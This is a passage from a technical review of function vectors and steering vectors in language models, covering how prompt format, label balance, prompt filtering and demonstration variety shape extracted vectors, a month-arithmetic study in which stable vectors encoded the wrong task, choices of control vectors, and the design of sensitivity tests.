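Li and colleagues removed template words such as "Review:" and "Label:" from the extraction prompts, which made context vectors less accurate. The template evidently contributes something useful to these vectors, presumably because the queries that receive them have the same template.

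*Causality ≠ Invariance* varied the prompts more, extracting function vectors for the same seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 (70B), vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. Vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered different concepts. The vectors therefore depended much more on format than on concept.

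Besides using a different template, the multiple-choice prompts required a letter as the answer and had three demonstrations, while the open-ended prompts had five. The letter answers aren't the main reason the vectors clustered by format, because the vectors still did so when the researchers had the model answer with a word.

The researchers then averaged over 50 prompts for each concept and format, and injected the resulting vectors into prompts that mixed the concept with translation into French. For the antonym of "salty", the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Averaging had not removed these traces of language and format because all 50 prompts behind each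 vector shared them. Vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did, so the language trace may have been a general tendency to answer in a foreign language.

Choosing different attention heads made the vectors much less dependent on format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* selected heads whose outputs are similar for prompts that show the same concept, whatever their format, and called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. For "salty", concept vectors from the three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 percentage points. In all four models, the top five heads chosen this way had no overlap with the top five for function vectors. However, concept vectors can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows but apparently can't start one, since they have almost no effect on queries without demonstrations.

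### Demonstrations compared with instructions

A prompt can also describe the task in words. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%.

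The attention heads selected using demonstrations mostly differed from those selected using instructions. The two sets of 20 shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 (3B) and four in Llama 3.1 (8B), both with and without instruction training. Even four is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. So a vector averaged over demonstration prompts may represent the task in a form specific to demonstrations, but that form is not entirely separate from the one instructions produce.

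Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors contain complementary information, but note that adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from steering more strongly.

### Seven ways to prompt for the same behaviour

Contrast pairs should reduce the template's effect, because the two texts in a pair share it and subtraction cancels what they have in common, but Braun's results suggest that the type of prompt still affects the vector. Braun made steering vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five demonstrations or the final answer. The cosine similarity between vectors from different types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

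If two vectors of equal length share only a task component and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is the task component's share of their squared length. A cosine of 0.07 would mean that the other 93% of the squared length depends on the type of prompt. Some of this difference comes from where Braun read the activations. Braun read them at the answer itself when the prompt included it, and just before the model answers when it didn't.

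On average, the seven types of vector steered about equally well, with none consistently best, and they tended to work on the same behaviours. The individual questions they worked on differed much more, and vectors from prompts with five demonstrations often worked on questions where other types failed. Two vectors with the same average effect may therefore not be interchangeable. With every type, at least 29% of answers moved away from the intended behaviour.

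Vectors from prompts with an instruction but no answer converged very quickly, but they did not steer better. For most behaviours, ten pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference. This is probably because Braun put text written for the behaviour before the questions. If every pair contrasts the same two instructions, the difference between those instructions is a large component that all pairs share, which makes the vector stable but doesn't necessarily make it steer better.

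### How often each label appears

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed with GPT-3 that label frequencies can bias ordinary prompting. When a prompt contained more positive than negative film reviews, the model predicted "positive" far too often (majority-label bias). On factual questions with four demonstrations in the prompt, the model repeated one of the four labels 50.2% of the time, when it should have done so only 24.7% of the time. Position could outweigh frequency. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, nearly 90% of predictions were negative.

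A vector could absorb the same bias. Suppose each positive demonstration adds $g_+$, each negative one adds $g_-$, and a share $p$ of the demonstrations is positive. Their average contribution is

$$\tfrac12(g_+ + g_-) + \big(p - \tfrac12\big)(g_+ - g_-)$$

The second term is the bias. If the pool is 80% positive, the bias is $0.3(g_+ - g_-)$, and using more prompts estimates it more precisely but does not reduce it. With a balanced pool and ten randomly drawn demonstrations, the positive share of a single prompt typically differs from one half by about 0.16. Because these random imbalances tend to cancel, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the typical difference to about 0.016.

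Two findings from Todd and colleagues suggest that function vectors contain label information. The selected heads attend mostly to the labels, and when function vectors are translated directly into words, the top words often come from the task's possible answers. The vectors must also contain other information, since an artificial vector that favoured the same words by the same amounts worked much less well.

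Zhao and colleagues measured the bias only in ordinary prompting, so their results don't show how much of it ends up in an extracted vector. Li and colleagues' test with random labels doesn't show this either, because it changed which label went with which input but probably left the labels about equally common.

A direct test could adapt a correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed for prompts. They replace the query with a meaningless input such as "N/A", record the probability of each label, and divide later predictions by these probabilities to correct the bias. In one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% when it should have been 50%. To test a vector, one could inject it while the model processes "N/A" and compare the label probabilities with and without it.

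Using the same number of demonstrations for each class, as Li and colleagues do, removes the second term in the formula but doesn't affect the model's existing bias toward some labels. On a balanced set of 14 topics, for example, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", partly because some label names are more common in its training data.

### Keeping only prompts that worked

Todd and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answers correctly, which can turn independent variation into a shared part. Suppose one component of $e_i$ has a standard normal distribution and the model succeeds only when that component is positive. The component's mean is zero over all prompts but 0.80 over the successful ones, and averaging more successful prompts won't reduce it.

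Keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly can also undo balancing. Suppose half the queries are positive reviews and half are negative, and the model correctly labels 95% of the positive ones and 60% of the negative ones. Then 61% of the remaining prompts have a positive query. The hidden state at the last token partly reflects the answer the model is about to give, so the average would lean towards "positive" even if every prompt had balanced demonstrations. Keeping equal numbers of successful prompts for each answer would prevent this.

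Davidson and colleagues select more strictly, using only successful prompts from the five best instructions for each task, because they want the clearest representation of the task. This may well produce a stronger vector, but that vector describes the model's response to unusually good prompts. Comparing it with a vector extracted without the filter would show how much the selection matters.

### Which remedy removes which part

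| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| More prompts | Independent variation | Everything the prompts share |
| A larger, more varied pool | Peculiarities of the examples | Template and label space |
| Several templates | Traces of each template | Anything common to all the templates |
| Balanced labels | Majority-label bias | The model's own label preferences |
| Subtracting the mean of general text | The offset common to all text | Template, pool and labels |
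| Subtracting the mean of shuffled-label prompts | Offset, template, label frequencies and most effects of the pool | Some task information is lost too |

Varying the template need not require more computation. One hundred prompts in a single template keep that template's whole contribution. If the same number of prompts are spread over F templates with unrelated contributions, the variance from the template falls to 1/F. How much this helps depends on how similar the vectors from different templates were to begin with. If that similarity is $c$, the average has a cosine with their common part of

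$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/F}}$$

Going from one template to ten raises this cosine from 0.71 to 0.95 when the similarity is 0.5, but only from 0.26 to 0.66 when the similarity is 0.07. If the templates differ only trivially, such as by using a colon instead of an arrow, much of the template's contribution may remain in the average.

Shuffled-label prompts, which Todd and colleagues used to select heads, would also make a closely matched baseline. Subtracting their mean should leave mainly the effect of how inputs pair with labels. But these prompts still reveal something about the task, so the subtraction also removes part of $t$. It removes information about the label space too, which the model may need to answer a bare query. The result could be a purer representation of the task but a weaker steering vector. Subtracting an average over other tasks in the same template would remove the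 template's effect and keep most of the information about the label space.

Subtraction also assumes that the template adds the same thing for every task. Braun already subtracted a closely matched text, and the directions of the resulting vectors still depended heavily on the type of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* suggests that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", which combines the task and the format. A baseline in the same format can't remove a part that depends on both, so extracting from several formats or choosing different heads is more promising.

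## Can a vector be stable and effective and still encode the wrong task?

To test an extracted vector, researchers usually check whether the model can do the task from demonstrations, whether repeated extractions give similar vectors, and whether injecting it raises accuracy. A 2026 study of month arithmetic in Llama 3.2 (3B), published as a forum post, found function vectors that passed all these checks but made the model do a different task.

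The intended task was to shift a month forward by k places, as in "March → June" for k = 3. The researchers tested whether the vectors for the twelve shifts (k = 0 to 11) form a circle, as a model's representations of the months do, and found no circle. To see how much the month names contributed to the vectors, they also extracted vectors from demonstrations that used only some of the months, and several of these vectors encoded the wrong task.

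### Fewer months, same number of demonstrations

The researchers followed Todd and colleagues' method with six pools of months. Every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so a smaller pool meant more repeats.

| Pool | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, worst shift | Margin after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 months | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
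| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The numbers of distinct months are what one would expect from 16 demonstrations drawn at random, with repeats, from the $m$ months in the pool other than the query:

$$m\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^{16}\right]$$

This gives 8.6 for the full pool ($m = 11$) and 3.0 for a four-month pool ($m = 3$), where each month would appear about five times in a prompt.

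The margin compares the intended answer with a rival one. After looking at the outputs, the researchers noticed that the model often gave a month next to the query, whatever the shift. For a query month $q$, the margin is

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=2}^{10}\Big[P(\text{answer} = q + k) - P(\text{answer} = q \pm 1)\Big]$$

It is +1 if the model always makes the intended shift and −1 if it always gives an adjacent month. The sum excludes shifts of 1 and 11, where the right answer is itself an adjacent month, and a shift of 0, where the right answer is only one month away from the rival answers.

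Even the full pool gave mediocre vectors, since a margin of +0.35 means that between 35% and 68% of the answers were right. With January–June, up to 34% could still have been right, so that vector may mix two tasks. The change is clearest for September–December, where about 95% of the answers were adjacent months, split almost evenly between the month before and the month after.

None of the usual checks revealed the fault. The researchers split each set of 100 extraction prompts in half and extracted a vector from each half. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.980 for the full pool and 0.991–0.993 for the smaller pools, so the faulty vectors were slightly more stable than the good ones. Injecting even the worst vectors made the right answer 3.3 times as probable and raised accuracy on bare queries from 0.08 to 0.26.

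### How a wrong vector tripled accuracy

Without a vector or demonstrations, the model simply repeated the query month. This is right only for a shift of 0, which gives an average accuracy of 1/12, or 0.08. For September–December, a margin of −0.94 leaves room for at most 3% right answers on shifts of 2 to 10. The average can then reach 0.26 only if the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 are right almost every time. With February as the query, the results would look like this:

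| Shift | Right answer | Without the vector | With the vector | Accuracy over all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | February | February | February | 100% → about 100% |
| 1 | March | February | March | 0% → about 100% |
| 3 | May | February | January or March | 0% → about 0% |
| 11 | January | February | January | 0% → about 100% |

The vectors for shifts of 2 to 10, including k = 3, fail on nearly every query. Yet the average accuracy over all twelve shifts rises from 1/12 to about 3/12, almost entirely because of shifts of 1 and 11. Reporting the spread across shifts would have exposed the problem, since three accuracies of 1 and nine of 0 have a standard deviation of 0.43, far larger than their mean of 0.25.

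The results rule out some simpler explanations. The September–December vectors did even worse on queries from those four months, with a margin of −1.000, so the vectors were not merely failing on unfamiliar months. None of the 672 tested combinations of faulty vectors, layers and strengths gave a positive margin, so the injection settings did not cause the failure either. The model could also do the intended task from demonstrations, even for query months that appeared in none of them.

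### Why low variety may change the vector

The researchers hypothesize that a prompt with few distinct months doesn't fully determine the task, so the vector encodes a similar, familiar task instead, a blend of "next item" and "previous item". They also hypothesize that prompting gets easier with fewer months because there are fewer possible wrong answers. However, accuracy with demonstrations peaked with the six-month pools and fell with the four-month ones, so lower variety did not always make prompting easier.

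"Underdetermined" may be a misleading term here, because when k = 3 every demonstration contradicts the adjacent-month rule (June is not next to March). In the ambiguous prompts of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, an example such as "let → let" fits two tasks at once. The model also usually inferred the right shift from the same kind of prompt, so the information was available to the model, but the averaged head outputs failed to capture that information or to convey it when injected.

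The choice of heads could be part of the reason. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from Llama 3 (8B) for adding a constant k, from 1 to 30, to a number. With five demonstrations in the prompt, the model scored 87%. Vectors from the top ten heads by Todd and colleagues' ranking scored only 5%, and those from the top 33 scored 31%. Hu and colleagues then searched for heads that worked well together, and a vector from the 33 they found scored 85%.

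They also replaced the outputs of 30 of these heads with their average over all values of k. Accuracy was still 79%, so three heads carried most of the information about k, while many of the others may have encoded only that the answer should be a number. Similarly, a month vector could encode a short move along the calendar without encoding the exact number of months. But this could explain why the margin changed with the pool only if the selected heads, or the information they carried, also changed.

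The model may instead have taken a shortcut. If the prompt includes "February → May" and the query is March, the model can go one month past May instead of working out the shift. Heads that do this would encode a one-month shift, which would make a query without demonstrations produce an adjacent month. However, the model did just as well on months far from any demonstration, where the shortcut is less useful, so the shortcut is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

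The experiment also can't separate the effect of variety from two other differences between the pools. All four pools with negative margins are runs of consecutive months, while the nine-month pool isn't. A pool of January, April, July and October would have four months with no neighbours. The smaller pools also reduce variety both within each prompt and across the whole collection of prompts. One could separate these two effects by limiting each prompt to three months but drawing a different three from the full calendar each time. If the margin recovered, averaging over varied prompts would be enough to fix the vector. If it stayed negative, the problem would lie within each prompt.

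The finding comes from one model and one family of tasks. Only one extraction method worked; Hendel and colleagues' method had no useful effect for middle values of k, even with all twelve months. The researchers have registered a follow-up with another family of tasks, but no replication seems to have been published yet.

### What agreement between two halves can detect

The two halves of the extraction prompts contained different random draws from the same months, so comparing them could detect only variation between draws. A smaller pool makes the halves more alike, which probably explains why the faulty vectors were more stable. A high cosine similarity was also easy to reach because the vectors for all twelve shifts shared a component that made up 80–95% of each vector. If this percentage refers to squared length, even vectors for two different shifts would have a similarity of about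 0.80–0.95.

Comparing vectors from disjoint pools would also detect the peculiarities of each pool, but it can miss a defect that both pools share. In the month study, the January–June and July–December pools were disjoint, and both gave negative margins.

Small domains make this hard to avoid, because splitting twelve months into two pools halves the variety. One could compare the two halves with each other and with the full pool, and check the answers as well as the vectors. Tasks with hundreds of possible inputs, such as translation, allow disjoint pools that are each varied enough. Separate clusters for different tasks would not show that the vectors encode the right tasks, because each vector could encode a wrong task and still differ clearly from the others.

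### Scoring against the likeliest rival

Injection accuracy can't distinguish two tasks on queries where they have the same answer. Suppose a country's largest city is its capital in 75% of the test queries. A vector that makes the model name the largest city would then score 75% on capitals and could easily be mistaken for an imperfect capitals vector. It would score zero on a test limited to countries whose largest city isn't the capital, such as Australia and Turkey.

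The margin in the month study is based on the same idea, and it needs no extra model runs if the outputs from the accuracy test were saved. In an antonym task, the rival answer might be a synonym, and in a past-tense task it might be the unchanged verb. In the mixed letter-case task of Dong and colleagues, it would be the right letter in the wrong case.

A vector can also encode a superficial feature of the answer instead of the intended task. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests whether a steering vector changes the meaning of a multiple-choice answer or just favours an option letter. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer encoding but about zero when the researchers reversed it. If the vector had acted only on meaning, reversing the letters should have made little difference.

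A rival task chosen after looking at the outputs may fit them partly by chance. This is not a serious concern in the month study, where 95% of answers match a simple rule, but it could be with a smaller margin. Choosing the rival task on some of the queries and scoring it on the others avoids this problem.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested 36 candidate transfers between simple operations, such as moving forward or back in a list. Shan built each vector from the difference between Qwen2.5 (7B)'s hidden states for two operations on the same input, not from demonstrations, and added it to the hidden state for an input of another type, such as a letter instead of a number. Five candidates passed on the data used to choose the layers and three passed on separate confirmation data, but only one passed on both.

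### Random vectors are often too weak a comparison

For the successful candidate, the right vector produced about 55% of the full change from one operation to the other. Vectors for a wrong operation produced 29%, and random vectors of the same length produced about 3%. Comparing the right vector only with random vectors would suggest an effect of 52 points, but only 27 points were specific to the intended operation.

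The researchers who studied months found a similar problem when they set thresholds for their tests. To estimate what score could arise by chance, they first generated 300 sets of random data and took the highest score. They also tried keeping the real vectors but shuffling which vector belonged to which shift. The random-data threshold was about 150 times lower than the shuffled one on two tests and 100 times higher on another. The two thresholds roughly agreed on the remaining tests.

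They treat the shuffled thresholds as correct. This makes sense for testing whether a vector fits its own task better than the others, because shuffling preserves everything the real vectors have in common. Random data lack the large component that all twelve month vectors share, so almost any real vector could look significant if the test responds to that component.

The choice of control sometimes makes little difference. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors for behaviours with random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts by a similar amount. All three kinds of control had average effects near zero, while the steering vectors averaged 0.124. But each comparison used only 20 control vectors, so even a steering vector that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, just under 5%.

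Shuffled vectors can also be too similar to the real one. *SteerCheck* (2026) makes them by randomly reversing the difference within each contrast pair before averaging, and warns that the result may still line up with the original direction. Suppose each of $n$ differences is $t + e_i$, where $t$ is the common direction and $e_i$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After random reversals, both the remaining part of $t$ and the remaining noise shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The share of the vector's expected squared length that still lies along $t$ is therefore

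$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \sigma^2}$$

for any number of pairs. If $t$ has length 3 and the noise variance is 27, that share is 25%. Rescaling the shuffled vector to its original length would then restore a substantial push along $t$, either forwards or backwards. *SteerCheck* does not conclude that the overlap makes the test invalid, but it does mean that a shuffled vector may have a real effect on the task.

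It is therefore best to use more than one comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that random directions matching the spread of real activations test whether any typical direction would have the effect. Shuffled labels test whether the extraction procedure produces the effect without the right labels. Real vectors for other tasks test whether the effect is specific to this task.

### Comparison with the model's own activations

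*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether an effective function vector recreates the activation the model produces when it does the task normally. The tasks were forming the past tense in Qwen2.5 (7B) and translating English to Spanish in Llama 3.1 (8B), with 64 test prompts each. Every prompt had ten demonstrations and came in two versions, one with correct labels and one with shuffled labels.

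They then changed the last token's hidden state in the shuffled version and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to an alternative. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying in the correct version's hidden states at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5, past tense | Llama 3.1, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
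| Function vector at its chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the hidden states of the two versions at that layer. The function vectors were typically 77 times this length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size. So an effective vector doesn't have to resemble the state the model reaches by itself at the same layer.

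The experiment's setup limits what this result shows. Shih and colleagues injected the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but the heads they had selected are in layer 13 or later. The state copied from the correct prompt therefore couldn't yet contain what those heads add. The vector may work by supplying their output early, which would make it look out of place at layers 7 and 8. The rest of the prompt also still had shuffled labels, which later layers could attend to again.

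Information at other token positions may matter too. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a classifier could identify the task from activations with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at one position never transferred the task. Replacing the activations at several positions, about 30% of the way through the model, transferred it 96% of the time. Evidently, changing an activation doesn't always change the task, even when the task can be read from that activation.

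The Qwen results are more directly relevant to the month study. Another task's vector worked at least as well for past tense as the past-tense vector did, so a test of average effect would have accepted the wrong vector. The scoring may have contributed, because it compared the correct answer with another answer from the same task. If the query is "walk" and the alternative is "sang", any vector that draws attention to the query could make "walked" more likely than "sang" without conveying anything about tense. The unchanged verb "walk" would have been a harder alternative. In Llama, only the right task's vector had a clearly positive effect. Each model was tested on only one task, though, so the difference between the models may come from the task.

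Shih and colleagues also used two arbitrary labels and stated in the prompt which one stood for the right answer. Without a vector, Qwen followed this assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. When the assignment was swapped, the vector's effect did not switch with it, and part of the effect stayed with the same literal label. The vectors therefore can't have encoded only an abstract preference for the correct answer.

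In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a model to track a changing state and located the directions that stored one part of that state. Editing those directions produced the intended next state 80% of the time. Using a function vector did so 64% of the time, although only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in those directions. So two interventions can have similar effects on the output while making different changes inside the model.

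### Designing a sensitivity test

A test of how demonstrations affect a vector should change one property at a time. Variety needs its own row because it usually changes with the number of demonstrations or the size of the pool.

| Property to vary | How to vary it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of examples | Draw from disjoint pools | Pool size, variety and label balance |
| Variety | Change the number of distinct inputs per prompt | K and the overall pool |
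| Order | Rearrange each prompt | The demonstrations |
| Number (K) | Add demonstrations | Variety in one version; let it grow in another |
| Template | Rewrite the same prompts | Demonstrations, order and query |
| Label noise | Use random errors, then systematic ones | Inputs and their order |

Using several templates for both extraction and injection gives the most complete check of format. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested all 56 ordered pairs of different templates from a set of eight for each task, or 4,032 combinations across 12 tasks and six models.

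Testing every combination of ten pools, five orders and three settings for each of the other four properties would take 4,050 vectors, or 405,000 extraction runs at 100 prompts per vector. Changing one property at a time from a common starting point takes only 22 vectors, but it misses interactions between properties, and at least one is likely. Hu and colleagues found that when the signal from one demonstration contains an error, signals from later ones often push in the opposite direction, so the effect of a wrong label probably depends on its position. Testing every combination of order and noise would check for this and add only eight vectors.

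For each property, the results should include the mean injection accuracy, its spread, the worst case and the margin over the most likely rival. Ten pools are a reasonable minimum for measuring the spread. With ten, the true standard deviation could still be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with five that range would widen to 0.6 to 2.9 times. Each task's results should also be reported separately, because the average over twelve shifts hid nine failures in the month study.

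The test should also cover several models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work on steering methods, including function vectors and task vectors, mostly reported results for only a few models. Using more demonstration pools makes the estimate for one model more precise, but it can't show whether another model would be equally sensitive to its demonstrations.
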